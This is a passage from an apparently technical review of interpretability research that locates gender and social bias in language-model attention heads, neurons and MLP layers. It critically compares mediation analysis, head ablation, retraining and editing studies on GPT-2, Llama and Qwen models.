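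Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, so the figure for all heads is what remains after some cancel others out. For example, if five heads had effects of 0.10, 0.04, 0.03, −0.03 and −0.04, the total would be 0.10, and the first head alone would match it even though the other four also had effects. Yan and colleagues found that about half of the components in each model increased the measured bias and the other half reduced it.

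Their results also suggest that the effect may be concentrated in even fewer than ten heads. With all 160 WinoBias sentences and a slightly different average, the best single head in GPT-2 small scored 0.105, while the best 40% of heads found by a greedy search together scored only 0.120.

Head 5-10 (layer 5, head 10), which Vig had found by eye in 2019 in the doctor and nurse example, had one of the three largest indirect effects in the 2020 experiment. In an example about a nurse and a farmer, this head attended to the person the stereotype predicts. Head 5-8 attended to the words after that person, and head 4-6 attended to the other person. Changing the weights of head 5-10 changed the model's predictions on average across many sentences, but this doesn't establish that the head produced the particular continuations Vig saw. Vig and colleagues found largely the same strongest heads with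 other versions of the test sets, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

They also replaced the attention weights of all heads at once. In every GPT-2 model except DistilGPT-2, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect, so most of the effect of swapping the pronoun passed through attention weights. The rest passed through other routes. For example, the vector for "he" might make "was caring" less likely regardless of which occupations the sentence mentions.

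For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, unlike in Pearl's aspirin case. This happens when changing a head's weights has about the same effect whether the prompt contains "she" or "he". Vig and colleagues compared these two effects for every head and sentence, and a straight line with a slope of 1.04 fitted the results fairly well (R² = 0.78).

In two other text generators, Transformer-XL and XLNet, the effect was also concentrated in a few heads. The results for BERT and similar models were less clear. These models fill in blanks, so there is no single obvious way to calculate the probability of a continuation several words long. Vig and colleagues tried six methods, which gave total effects for BERT-Large ranging from 0.30 to 0.95. The effect was concentrated in a few heads under some scoring methods but not others.

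### Neurons and the arithmetic of ratios

The neurons with the strongest effects were in the word embeddings (the vectors a model starts from) and the first layer. In GPT-2 small, about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of all the neurons together, and 57% of that 4% were in the embeddings or the first layer. This is not very surprising, because the prompts differ in only one word and that difference enters the model through the embeddings. In GPT-2 the effect dropped sharply after the embeddings, but in most of the other models it declined more gradually, and in Transformer-XL it grew over the first third of the layers.

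Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another, whereas attention heads work mostly independently. In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate indirect effects summed to 4.0, but replacing all the neurons at once produced an effect of 112.3. In GPT-2 XL, the figures were 2.9 and 225.2. For heads, the sum and the joint effect differed by at most 11.3%.

The ratio could produce much of this contrast by itself. If 20 neurons each multiply y by 1.25, regardless of what the others do, each has an indirect effect of 0.25, and the effects sum to 5. Together they multiply y by 1.25^20, or about 86.7, so their joint effect is about 85.7. If 20 heads each multiply y by 1.01, their effects sum to 0.20 and their joint effect is about 0.22. The heads look independent only because their effects are small. Using the logarithm of y would turn the multiplication into addition and make the comparison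 fairer.

Yan and colleagues found pairs of heads in GPT-2 small whose joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects, so a developer who ranks components one at a time can miss a combination that matters. Testing combinations is slow, because a greedy search for ten heads out of 144 has to test 144 + 143 + … + 135 = 1,395 combinations, each on every sentence. Vig and colleagues thought this would take too much computation for neurons, so they ranked neurons by their separate effects and added them in groups of 96.

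### What the total effect measures

A model with no bias about nurses would still have a large total effect in the nurse example. If "he" and "she" were equally likely after "The nurse said that", y would be 1. After "The man said that", y could be 13.1, because a man is male by definition. The total effect would then be 13.1 / 1 − 1 = 12.1.

The original effect of 92.6 means that y became 93.6 times as large. This is approximately the preference for "he" after "man" (13.1) multiplied by the preference for "she" after "nurse" (7.1). Only the second factor reflects a stereotype about nurses, since the first reflects knowledge that any competent model of English should have.

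The size of that first factor depends on the wording. Across the 17 openings, "he" was between 3.0 and 55.4 times as likely as "she" after "man", with an average of 21.9. After "woman", "she" was between 2.5 and 45.1 times as likely as "he", with an average of 17.2. A model that gave the two pronouns equal probability after every profession, but had these ratios after "man" and "woman", would have an average total effect of between 16 and 21. The untrained model's total effect of 0.12 does not help separate the two factors, because an untrained model has learned neither the stereotypes nor the meaning of "man".

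Indirect effects have the same problem. Suppose a neuron encodes only that "man" is male. Replacing its value for "nurse" with its value for "man" would raise the probability of "he", so the neuron would rank as a source of bias. Removing it could damage the model's grammar without making the model fairer.

The WinoBias design mostly avoids this. "She" and "he" have definite genders, but "was screaming" and "was caring" do not, so a model without stereotypes should give the same ratio after either pronoun and have a total effect of 0. An association between "she" and caring could still produce an effect without any stereotype about nurses or farmers, but that would be a different social bias from the one the sentence is meant to test.

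A few extreme cases can also dominate the average of a ratio. If 99 prompts each have a total effect of 1 and one prompt has an effect of 1,000, the average is about 11, even though no prompt has an effect near 11. Yan and colleagues searched for the sets of neurons with the largest joint effect on the professions prompts. Using at most 15% of GPT-2 XL's neurons, they found an average effect of 6.6 × 10¹¹, compared with 3.12 for the best of 1,000 random sets. The probability of the stereotypical word almost certainly fell to nearly zero in some prompts, so the larger average is a poor measure of how biased the model is in ordinary use.

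*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) calculates total, direct and indirect effects for each layer by subtracting one probability from another. The differences cannot exceed 1, so no single prompt can dominate the average to the same degree. But a change from 0.1% to 1% hardly counts, even though it is tenfold.

Vig and colleagues also report the professions results separately by stereotype. For GPT-2 small, the average was 129.36 for stereotypically female professions and 15.16 for stereotypically male ones. They suggest that society may view women's professions more narrowly. But the two labels may be swapped. About 82% of the professions that belong in this comparison are stereotypically male, yet for most of the models, the overall average is consistent with the two group averages only if about 82% of the prompts are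 in the group labelled female.

To study gender-neutral language, the researchers replaced each profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The total effects were between 7.5 and 12.5 in the four models from DistilGPT-2 to GPT-2 large, and the effect was spread more evenly across the layers. But "they" can also refer to a group, as in "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", and the probabilities do not distinguish this use from the singular "they".

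### Comparison with stereotypes and other measures

If the total effect measures stereotyping, it should be larger for more stereotyped occupations. Vig and colleagues found only a weak relationship in the WinoBias and Winogender sentences. The correlation between the logarithm of the total effect and the difference in how stereotyped the two people's roles are was between 0.17 and 0.26, depending on the model, which accounts for at most about 7% of the variation. For the professions prompts, the correlation with people's ratings of each profession was between 0.35 and 0.45, or at most about 20% of the variation.

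They attribute the lower figures to the smaller number of sentences and the more complicated relations within them. Winogender has no gender statistics for participants such as "the customer", so they assumed that the participant's stereotype was the opposite of the occupation's, which could also weaken the correlation. The filter could weaken it too, because it removes the sentences with the weakest effects and a narrower range usually lowers a correlation. Even so, most of the variation in the total effect comes from something other than the stereotypes they measured. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) raises a similar doubt about scores from later searches for biased heads.

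Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with three other measures, all of which rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1. The normalised difference subtracts one probability from the other and compares the result before and after the change. The relative maximum is the logarithm of the largest factor by which either probability changes. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in the two probabilities.

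| Measure, filtered WinoBias | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | XL divided by small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratio | 0.249 | 1.049 | 4.2 |
| Relative maximum | 0.183 | 0.446 | 2.4 |
| Normalised difference | 0.079 | 0.205 | 2.6 |
| Total variation distance | 0.405 | 0.456 | 1.1 |

GPT-2 XL has a larger effect than GPT-2 small on every measure, and broadly the same heads and layers stand out. Vig and colleagues conclude that their findings do not depend on the measure. This is fair for the ranking of components, but less so for the size of the increase between the two models, which ranges from about 10% to more than fourfold. The last row is also doubtful, because by their definitions the total variation distance should be no larger than the normalised difference, but for GPT-2 small it is five times as large.

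Changing the formula does not remove the problem with "man" either. If a model is evenly split between "he" and "she" after "nurse" and has a ratio of 13.1 after "man", replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the rescaled probability of "he" from 50% to 93%. Every measure in the table would show this as a large effect.

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, compared the total effect with CrowS-Pairs, a different kind of bias test. They tried to reduce bias in GPT-2 small in two ways, by training it on text with the genders swapped and by using dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. The CrowS-Pairs score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model prefers the stereotypical version, so the ideal score is 50.

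| GPT-2 small | Total effect | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.865 | 56.87 |
| Gender-swapped text | 2.046 | 54.96 |
| Dropout | 1.858 | 57.63 |
| Trained to detect toxic comments | 0.122 | 47.71 |

Dropout reduced the total effect by about a third but made the CrowS-Pairs score slightly worse. The original model's total effect is very different from the 112.28 that Vig and colleagues reported for GPT-2 small. Jeoung and Diesner used four sentence openings, while the earlier experiment used 17, and total effects from different sets of prompts are hard to compare.

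In the last row, training on toxic comments reduced the total effect to 0.122, almost exactly the 0.12 that Vig and colleagues found for an untrained model. The model may have lost its stereotypes about professions, or it may have lost much of its ability to predict "he" after "man", which classifying comments does not require. Reporting y separately for the profession and for "man" or "woman" would distinguish between these explanations.

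## Are particular attention heads responsible for social bias?

Mediation analysis ranks attention heads by how much of the effect of changing one word passes through them. Later studies call the top-ranked heads "biased", and some remove or retrain them to make a model fairer. Whether this works depends on what the ranking measures, which differs considerably between studies.

### Scoring heads with a bias metric

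Yang, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, scored heads using the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which examines a model's word vectors. For a word such as "emotional" or "doctor", SEAT takes the average similarity to female words ("she", "woman") minus the average similarity to male words ("he", "man"). It then compares words stereotyped as female with words stereotyped as male:

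SEAT = |average for female-stereotyped words − average for male-stereotyped words| / standard deviation over all these words

If the two averages are 0.05 and −0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.05, the score is 1.4. A score of 0 means no association, and the maximum is 2 when the two lists are the same length. The base version of BERT scored 1.35, and GPT-2 small scored 0.351.

To measure each head's contribution to bias, Yang and colleagues multiplied its output by a number m, which is normally 1. Setting m to 0 would remove the head. A head's bias score is the gradient of SEAT with respect to m, so a positive score means reducing m slightly would lower SEAT. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all heads.

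Most of the 144 heads in each model scored close to zero, and a few scored much higher. The high-scoring heads did not cluster at any depth. Every head with a positive score counts as biased under the paper's definition, which covers 45 heads in BERT, or almost a third.

Yang and colleagues then checked whether these heads also attend differently to men and women. In a sentence about women from The Red Pill, a Reddit forum, the rescaled attention weight from "emotional" to "women" was 0.0167 in one biased BERT head. When they replaced "women" with "men", the weight was 0.0073. Over 500 sentences, such swaps significantly lowered the average weight in the biased heads but not in the others, and the result was similar for GPT-2. Changing only one word is a strength of the test, but if most of the sentences were about women, a head that always attends more to "women" than to "men" would pass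 regardless of the stereotype. The paper doesn't report how many sentences were about each gender.

### Removing or retraining the heads

Yang and colleagues tested removal only in BERT. Pseudo-perplexity is a version of perplexity for models that fill in blanks, and lower is better.

| Heads removed from BERT | SEAT | Pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| 3 with the highest bias scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
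| 3 with the lowest bias scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| 3 at random | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| All 45 with positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
| 45 at random | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Removing the top three heads lowered SEAT by about 10% and barely affected the model's general ability, with results on nine language-understanding tasks staying within about three points of the original. Removing the other 42 biased heads as well did not improve SEAT further and did much more damage. The score is limited here because it is a gradient, which predicts the effect of turning one head down slightly, not of removing dozens.

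Yang and colleagues also used SEAT both to select the heads and to judge the result, so they tried a second measure, based on the probabilities BERT gives to "he" and "she" in sentences about different subjects. Removing 15 heads reduced the association of men with mathematics and women with the arts from 1.23 to 0.71. For career and family, the association stayed at 1.39 when they removed ten heads and rose to 1.57 when they removed all 45. They did not try removing fewer than ten heads on this measure, so it doesn't confirm the result for the top three. Based on this work, *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* nevertheless describes heads as compact carriers of biased information, and looks for more of them in GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2.

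Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, retrained heads instead of removing them. They worked on GPT-2 small and patched in values using the professions prompts of Vig and colleagues, such as "The nurse said that". Three methods each selected about ten heads:

- Mediation analysis ranked heads by their indirect effect on the pronoun.
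- Automated circuit discovery deleted connections between components as long as the model's preference between the pronouns survived.
- A learned mask covered all heads at once. Training adjusted it to change the pronoun as much as possible while replacing few heads and disturbing the rest of the output little.

Five heads appeared in all three selections. The methods used the same prompts and replacement values, so their agreement shows that the choice of search method matters little, but the same heads might not stand out on other text.

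Chintam and colleagues then trained only the selected heads on sentences with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. The table shows percentage changes from the original model, and positive numbers are improvements.

| Part of GPT-2 retrained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads from mediation analysis | +3.5 | +1.4 | −16.6 |
| Ten heads from the learned mask | +4.8 | +0.9 | −17.5 |
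| Ten random heads | −0.2 | +1.9 | −17.0 |
| Last four attention layers | −0.2 | +4.2 | −12.6 |
| Whole model | −1.4 | +4.6 | −44.2 |

On CrowS-Pairs, the selected heads did better than random ones, so the selection had picked out something relevant. But the improvement was small, with the learned mask reducing stereotypical choices from 58% to 55%. On WinoBias, the selected heads did no better than random ones. Retraining ten heads worsened perplexity much less than retraining the whole model did, but by about the same amount whether the heads were selected or random.

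Alam's audit of DiffHeads, a 2026 method, produced the least favourable results. DiffHeads prompts a chatbot to choose between two groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy. A reply counts as unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines. The method scores each head's contribution to the replies, then removes the heads that score highly for unfair replies but not for fair ones.

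The score measures a head's output along a reference direction. The original description does not fully define that direction. Alam tried two versions of the score, one taking the direction from the last layer and the other from the head's own layer. Each version selected ten heads per model. The table gives the share of unfair replies to 80 new questions, excluding replies that were neither fair nor unfair.

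| Model | No heads removed | Last-layer direction | Own-layer direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.2% | 77.5% | 87.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 70.8% | 58.2% | 79.5% |

The only apparent improvement was in Llama, but that model was damaged. About 31% of its replies fitted neither category, so Alam excluded the result. The share of unfair replies rose in the other three cases, though only one of the increases was statistically significant.

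For comparison, Alam removed random sets of ten heads from the same layers. In Qwen, the share of unfair replies then ranged from 64% to 100%, so comparing against a single random set could make almost any selection look good or bad. The experiment could still detect a real effect. When Alam instead removed heads that scored highly for fair replies but not for unfair ones, 8 fair replies in Qwen and 13 in Llama became unfair, and no unfair replies became fair.

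Alam selected heads using 60 questions, compared with 2,516 in the original study, and used compressed models, so a full replication might select better heads. In these two models, however, the prompt mattered far more than the heads. The questions told the model to play a character, and omitting that instruction in Qwen reduced unfair replies from 97% to 18% on a related set of questions.

### Attention that follows the answer

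Other studies rank layers or heads by their attention to the possible answers. In *Attention Speaks Volumes*, Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2024) used questions that the text does not answer. In one, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the question is "Who was not comfortable using the phone?" They measured the attention weight from the last token of the prompt to each person. They averaged this weight over all heads in a layer, so the method can locate layers but not heads.

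They considered ranking layers by the difference between the two weights, but used the weight on the person the model preferred because this reduced bias more. A layer that attends strongly and equally to both people can therefore rank as biased. In GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, the top-ranked layers were typically in the last third of the model.

Adiga and colleagues then reduced the attention to the preferred person in the three top-ranked layers. For each prompt, they searched for the reduction that brought the two people closest to equally probable. Their bias score improved by 0.28 on average, and perplexity rose by only 0.82%. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because they selected for equal probabilities and could leave the attention weights unchanged if nothing helped. The method also aims for equal probabilities regardless of which answer is the stereotype. If the text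 had stated that the grandson struggled with the phone, the same adjustment would have made the correct answer less probable.

*Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne et al., 2026) scored individual heads in five newer models: Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for reasoning. The questions came from the gender sections of BBQ, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and from SocioEconomicQA, which asks questions about money such as "Who consistently misses bill payments?" Each question offered a stereotypical answer, an anti-stereotypical answer and a version of "unknown", which was always correct.

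The models answered either directly or after the instruction "Let's think step by step". The instruction had mixed effects. On BBQ, Llama chose "unknown" for 43% of questions when it answered directly and 76% when it reasoned first. On StereoSet, Qwen2.5-7B went from 82% to 75%. The written reasoning contained explicitly biased statements only on SocioEconomicQA, the one benchmark released after the models' training data ended. Pearman and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to be careful with the older benchmarks.

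These figures should be treated with caution, because an appendix table gives 53% and 49% for the same two StereoSet results. The paper defines its bias score as stereotypical answers minus anti-stereotypical answers, divided by the number of questions. Qwen2.5-32B chose "unknown" 99.9% of the time on BBQ, so its score should be within about 0.001 of zero, but the paper reports −1. The Qwen scores apparently leave out the "unknown" answers, so they are not comparable with those for Llama and Mistral.

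To score heads, Pearman and colleagues defined a Stereotype Attention Score. For each position in the prompt, let a be the head's attention weight on the stereotypical token and b its weight on the anti-stereotypical one. The score is the sum over all positions of

(a + b) × log(a/b)

With natural logarithms, weights of 0.3 and 0.1 contribute 0.4 × 1.10 = 0.44. Weights of 0.03 and 0.01 have the same ratio but contribute only 0.044, so heads that put little weight on either token score close to zero. Equal weights contribute nothing, and a negative score means that the head favours the anti-stereotypical token. At positions between the two tokens, the later token has a weight of zero, which makes the logarithm infinite. The paper doesn't explain how the code handles those positions.

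Pearman and colleagues reported this score for the three Qwen models on StereoSet, averaged separately for each type of answer. When a model gave the stereotypical answer, its heads attended more to the stereotypical token. They attended more to the anti-stereotypical token when it gave the anti-stereotypical answer, and almost equally to both when it answered "unknown". Step-by-step reasoning made the attention more balanced but did not consistently reduce these heads' activity.

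The largest differences occurred in clusters of neighbouring heads:

| Model | Layers | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | around 8 | 22–27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14–16 | 0–9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15–17 | 18–24 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ | around 20 | 16–23 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ | 36 | 15–24 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ | 35–38 | 35–37 |

The clusters may partly reflect the models' design. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads per layer but only four sets of keys and values, so each group of seven neighbouring heads shares the same keys. Heads 22–27 are all in one group, which makes it less surprising that they attend to the same tokens.

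Pearman and colleagues write that these clusters "appear to play a decisive role in answer selection". They didn't ablate any heads or change any attention weights, so they infer this role from a correlation. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the causal link between attention patterns and biased outputs is contested.

At least three other explanations fit the same pattern. Other parts of the model might settle on an answer before these heads attend to the chosen option. The score might also reflect the answer directly, because Pearman and colleagues computed it after appending the model's answer to the prompt. A head that links the answer "1" back to option 1 would then attend more to whichever option the model had chosen. This affects only the answer token's own attention weights, so it would be easy to check by leaving that position out of the sum.

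A model's preference for the first option could also produce the pattern. Pearman and colleagues shuffled the order of the options but grouped the prompts by the model's answer. If a model tends to choose the first option, the stereotypical token will come first more often in the prompts it answers stereotypically. A head that always attends to the first option would then appear to follow the stereotype.

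The same paper gives another reason to doubt that the heads are decisive. Pearman and colleagues trained probes to predict the type of answer from the vector at the answer token. For each model they chose two layers with strongly biased attention, one with little bias and one at random. The table gives the share of StereoSet prompts for which the probe matched the model's answer.

| Model and layer | Biased attention | Direct answer | After reasoning |
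|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 8 | High | 92.5% | 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | Random choice | 92.5% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 16 | High | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | Low | 100% | 84.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, layer 10 | Low | 62.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, layer 13 | Random choice | 57.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, layer 25 | High | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, layer 36 | High | 97.5% | 97.5% |

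In the 7B model, the layer with little biased attention scored highest for direct answers. In the 32B model, the layer with little biased attention scored much lower than those with a lot, but it was also the earliest layer tested. Pearman and colleagues found low scores only in early layers, so depth seems to matter more than biased attention. They conclude that biased information is present throughout the residual stream.

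The probes do not fully support that conclusion, because a probe that identifies which answer a model has just given may be detecting the answer itself rather than a bias that caused it. The StereoSet test sets had only about 40 prompts, and always guessing "unknown" would have been right for 80% of the 7B model's direct answers. Pearman and colleagues also warn that data may have leaked between training and testing, which would inflate the scores.

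### Early, middle or late layers

The studies differ on where the responsible heads are. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, so the clusters in both sizes of Qwen lie roughly 30% and 50–60% of the way through the model.

| Study | What it scores | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Effect of replacing attention weights | Middle layers |
| Chintam and colleagues | Effect of replacing a head's output | Mostly the last four of 12 layers |
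| Yang and colleagues | Gradient of SEAT | All layers |
| Adiga and colleagues | Attention to the preferred answer | Last third |
| Pearman and colleagues | Attention to one answer over the other | About 30% and 50–60% of the depth |
| Alam | Contribution to unfair but not fair replies | No concentration in late layers |

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) also found neurons linked to bias in the MLP layers, mostly in the deepest ones.

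The disagreement between Vig et al. and Chintam et al. is the most informative, because both ranked heads in GPT-2 small by a causal effect. Chintam et al. selected only heads in the second half of the model, which excludes head 5-10, one of the three strongest that Vig et al. found.

Chintam and colleagues attribute the difference to the dataset. Vig and colleagues used WinoBias and Winogender sentences, in which the model has to link a pronoun to one of two people. The prompt "The nurse said that" mentions only one person, and the model has to produce the pronoun. These tasks may well need different heads. Middle-layer heads could link "she" to one of the two people, while later heads could carry gender information from "nurse" to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

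But the intervention also changed. Vig and colleagues replaced only a head's attention weights, whereas Chintam and colleagues replaced its whole output. Suppose a head in a late layer gives a word a weight of 0.5 whether that word is "nurse" or "man". Swapping the weights would have no effect, because they are identical. Swapping the output would replace information about a nurse with information about a man. That could change the predicted pronoun, so the same head could rank at the bottom in one experiment and near the top in the other.

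The definition of bias also differs. With the professions prompts, but not the WinoBias sentences, a component can score highly just by encoding that "man" is male, so some of the late heads may carry gender information in general.

Existing results cannot distinguish between these explanations, because neither team ran its intervention on the other's sentences. The retraining results give some support to the dataset explanation, because retraining heads selected on professions prompts helped on CrowS-Pairs but not on WinoBias. But retraining the last four attention layers did improve results on WinoBias, so late layers can affect that task too. Running both interventions on both sets of prompts would show how much each difference matters, and would take little compute on a model the size of GPT-2 small.

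### Is "biased head" a stable label?

Vig and colleagues varied their sentences and found that the rankings of heads are fairly stable within one test. Alam computed head scores separately from two halves of the data and estimated the scores' reliability at about 0.95, where 1 would be perfect.

The rankings are much less stable when the test changes. In Alam's experiment, the two versions of the reference direction each gave a set of ten heads for Qwen, and only two heads were in both sets. Scores from direct answers also correlated only weakly with scores from step-by-step answers (0.29 to 0.49), although this estimate is based on only nine unfair step-by-step replies.

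A reliable ranking can also reflect something other than bias. Alam's scores at first seemed to track the length of the reply. In Qwen, ranking heads by their response to long replies almost exactly reversed the bias ranking (correlation −0.95). Refusals tend to be long and biased answers short, so length and bias were hard to separate. Alam then asked the same questions with instructions to answer briefly or at length, and recorded the scores of the heads already selected. Length explained only 1% of the variation in scores among the brief replies, while the choice of prompt explained 64% across all replies.

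Even with a fixed prompt, the score could not separate bias from the mention of a group. Of the 60 brief replies, 59 were either unfair and named a group or fair and named none, so a head that responds to the words "men" and "women" would get the same score as one that drives the choice between them.

Heads also depend on one another, as Yan and colleagues found for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. Kadem and Zheng point out that a head's importance is therefore not a property of that head alone.

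The evidence therefore supports calling a head "biased" only with respect to the prompts, score and intervention used to test it. Some heads do influence biased outputs under those conditions, but none of these studies has shown that the same head drives a stereotype across different kinds of text. Nor has any shown that removing the head makes a model fairer on a measure that was not used to choose it, while leaving the model's other abilities intact.

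## How much of the bias lies outside attention?

An attention map shows which positions a head copies from, but the bias may lie in what the head copies. Suppose a head has identical attention maps for "The nurse said that" and "The engineer said that", with a weight of 0.6 on "nurse" in the first and on "engineer" in the second. If the information at "nurse" favours "she" by 2 units and the information at "engineer" favours "he" by 2 units, the head moves the prediction 1.2 units towards "she" in the first prompt and 1.2 units towards "he" in the second.

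The association between nurses and women can enter the model before any attention head runs, in the word embedding for "nurse", or an MLP layer can add it later. MLP layers process each position separately, so they have no weights between tokens to show in an attention map. The residual stream then carries the association to later layers, where a head copies it to another position. Ablating that head would reduce the bias, which could make the head look like the source when it only moved the information.

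### Corrupting and restoring internal values

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, compared attention and MLP layers in GPT-2 medium with a form of activation patching. They used StereoSet sentences such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and its opposite, with "determined" in place of "soft". They measured bias as the absolute difference between the log probabilities of the two versions. They then added random noise to the embeddings of "girls" and "boys", rather than using a second prompt, to remove most of the information about which groups the sentence described. With the noise still in place, they restored one internal value at a time and measured how much of the difference came back.

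Across 500 sentences, restoring MLP layers at the group words had much more effect in the lower part of the model than restoring attention layers did. For gender, the effect peaked at layer 5 of 24. In the upper layers, the token just before "soft" or "determined" became important, presumably because attention heads had copied information about the group to that token.

The comparison somewhat favours MLP layers. At a group word, an attention head draws partly on other words, which received no noise. The MLP layer processes only the noisy vector, so there is more to restore in its output. The absolute difference also counts a preference for "determined" as bias, even though that preference goes against the stereotype.

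Xu and colleagues then tried to remove the bias by training small "editor" networks to calculate changes to the last weight matrix in chosen MLP layers. Training rewarded changes that made the two versions of a sentence equally probable and left the probability of the nonsense version ("fish") as it was. Without the second condition, GPT-2 medium's language score, which measures how often a model gives a meaningful word a higher probability than a nonsense one, fell by 52 points on the gender items rather than 9.

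| Model, gender items | Stereotype score before (ideal 50) | After | Change in language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.58 | 49.42 | −8.82 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.25 | 48.59 | −4.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.19 | 46.24 | −8.81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.25 | 49.18 | −13.42 |

A drop of 13 points in language ability is substantial, although Xu and colleagues describe the effect as small or absent. On three general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the largest drop was smaller, from 70.0% to 65.2%.

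The editors also calculated their changes from batches of the test sentences, so the stereotype scores mainly show that the method can balance sentences it has been given. Xu and colleagues checked whether the effect carried over to synonyms of the stereotyped words. Race scores moved closer to 50 in all four models, but Mistral's gender score went from 48.2 to 58.2. All four models had scored between 45 and 53 on the gender synonyms before editing, so there was little measured bias to remove.

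Editing worked best in the last few layers, although the tracing had pointed to the lower ones. Editing the first three layers damaged language ability more, especially in Mistral and Llama. Xu and colleagues suggest that later layers depend on the basic patterns stored there. The layer where a bias first appears may therefore not be the best place to correct it.

### How MLP layers and attention heads work in sequence

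In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) traced the influence of a single identity word through both kinds of layer. They gave Llama 3.2 1B about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Before each question, an instruction assigned the model a persona, such as "You are an Asian student" or "You are a good student". The correct answer doesn't depend on the persona, so any effect on accuracy is unwanted.

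The effects were small. The model answered 272 questions correctly only as a "good student" and 245 correctly only as a "bad student". Words for race and skin colour produced no clear pattern.

For the patching experiment, Poonia and Jain chose ten pairs of personas and, for each pair, the questions that only the first persona answered correctly. They ran the second persona's prompt but replaced one layer's output with the output from the first persona's run. Their score is the rise in the correct option's logit minus the average rise over all four options.

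The scores were consistently higher for MLP layers 1–3 and attention layers 9–11, in a model with 16 layers. Three further results suggest how these layers work together:

- Patching the first MLP layer only at the identity word had almost the same effect as patching it at every position.
- Only MLP layers near the end of the model affected the output directly, so the early ones must act through later layers.
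- Several heads in layers 9 to 13 attended more to racial identity words than to other identity words. When Poonia and Jain replaced early MLP values from the "Asian" run with values from the "good" run, these heads attended much less to the identity word, although the prompt still contained "Asian".

The early MLP layers apparently add information about the identity to the vector at that word. Heads in the middle layers respond to this information and copy it to later positions, where it influences the answer. An attention map would show a head attending to "Asian", but not that this attention depends on what an MLP layer added earlier. Because the same information passes through both kinds of layer, their effects overlap, and it makes little sense to divide a bias into MLP and attention shares that add up to 100%.

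The experiment is better evidence for this sequence than for where bias originates. Most pairs of prompts differ in only one word, as in Vig and colleagues' neuron experiment, so the first layers will carry the difference whether or not it involves a stereotype.

Poonia and Jain also found large effects when they patched values from the neutral prompt "You are a helpful assistant" into the "Asian student" and "White student" runs. They concluded that the patched layers introduced a bias that harmed the model's reasoning. But they had selected questions that only the neutral persona answered correctly. For "Asian student", there were 262 such questions, and another 227 that only the Asian student persona answered correctly. The same patch might well have made the answers to those 227 worse. The neutral prompt also differs from the persona prompts in two words rather than one, which could explain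 part of the larger effect.

The results for Llama 3.2 3B were similar. Qwen 2.5 1.5B also showed strong effects in its 18th MLP layer and first attention layer. Poonia and Jain examined individual heads only in the 1B model.

### Bias neurons in several languages

Gamboa and colleagues searched MLP layers for the neurons responsible for bias, using stereotypes in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. Their more successful method applies integrated gradients to neurons instead of words. For the prompt "___ are always too sensitive about things", it measures the gap between the probabilities of "Women" and "Men". It then raises one neuron's value from zero to its normal level in small steps and adds up how strongly the gap responds at each step. Neurons with the highest totals over many prompts count as bias neurons.

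Gamboa and colleagues tested these neurons by setting them to zero and giving the models BBQ questions that the accompanying text does not answer. The bias score is 0 for a model that favours neither group and 1 for one that always gives the stereotypical answer.

| Model | Bias score before | After | General accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
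| Gemma-3-4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Llama had by far the largest fall in bias, but it also lost the most general ability. Damage can lower the bias score by itself, because a model that guesses at random among the three options picks each person equally often and scores 0. The score also covers only the 150 stereotypes on which each model was initially most biased, and extreme values tend to fall after almost any disturbance. The main comparison was with neurons that a second method selected because they were active mostly on stereotyped sentences. Setting those to zero reduced bias by only 1% to 20%. Setting an equal number of random neurons to zero would better show how much of the fall in bias came from damage.

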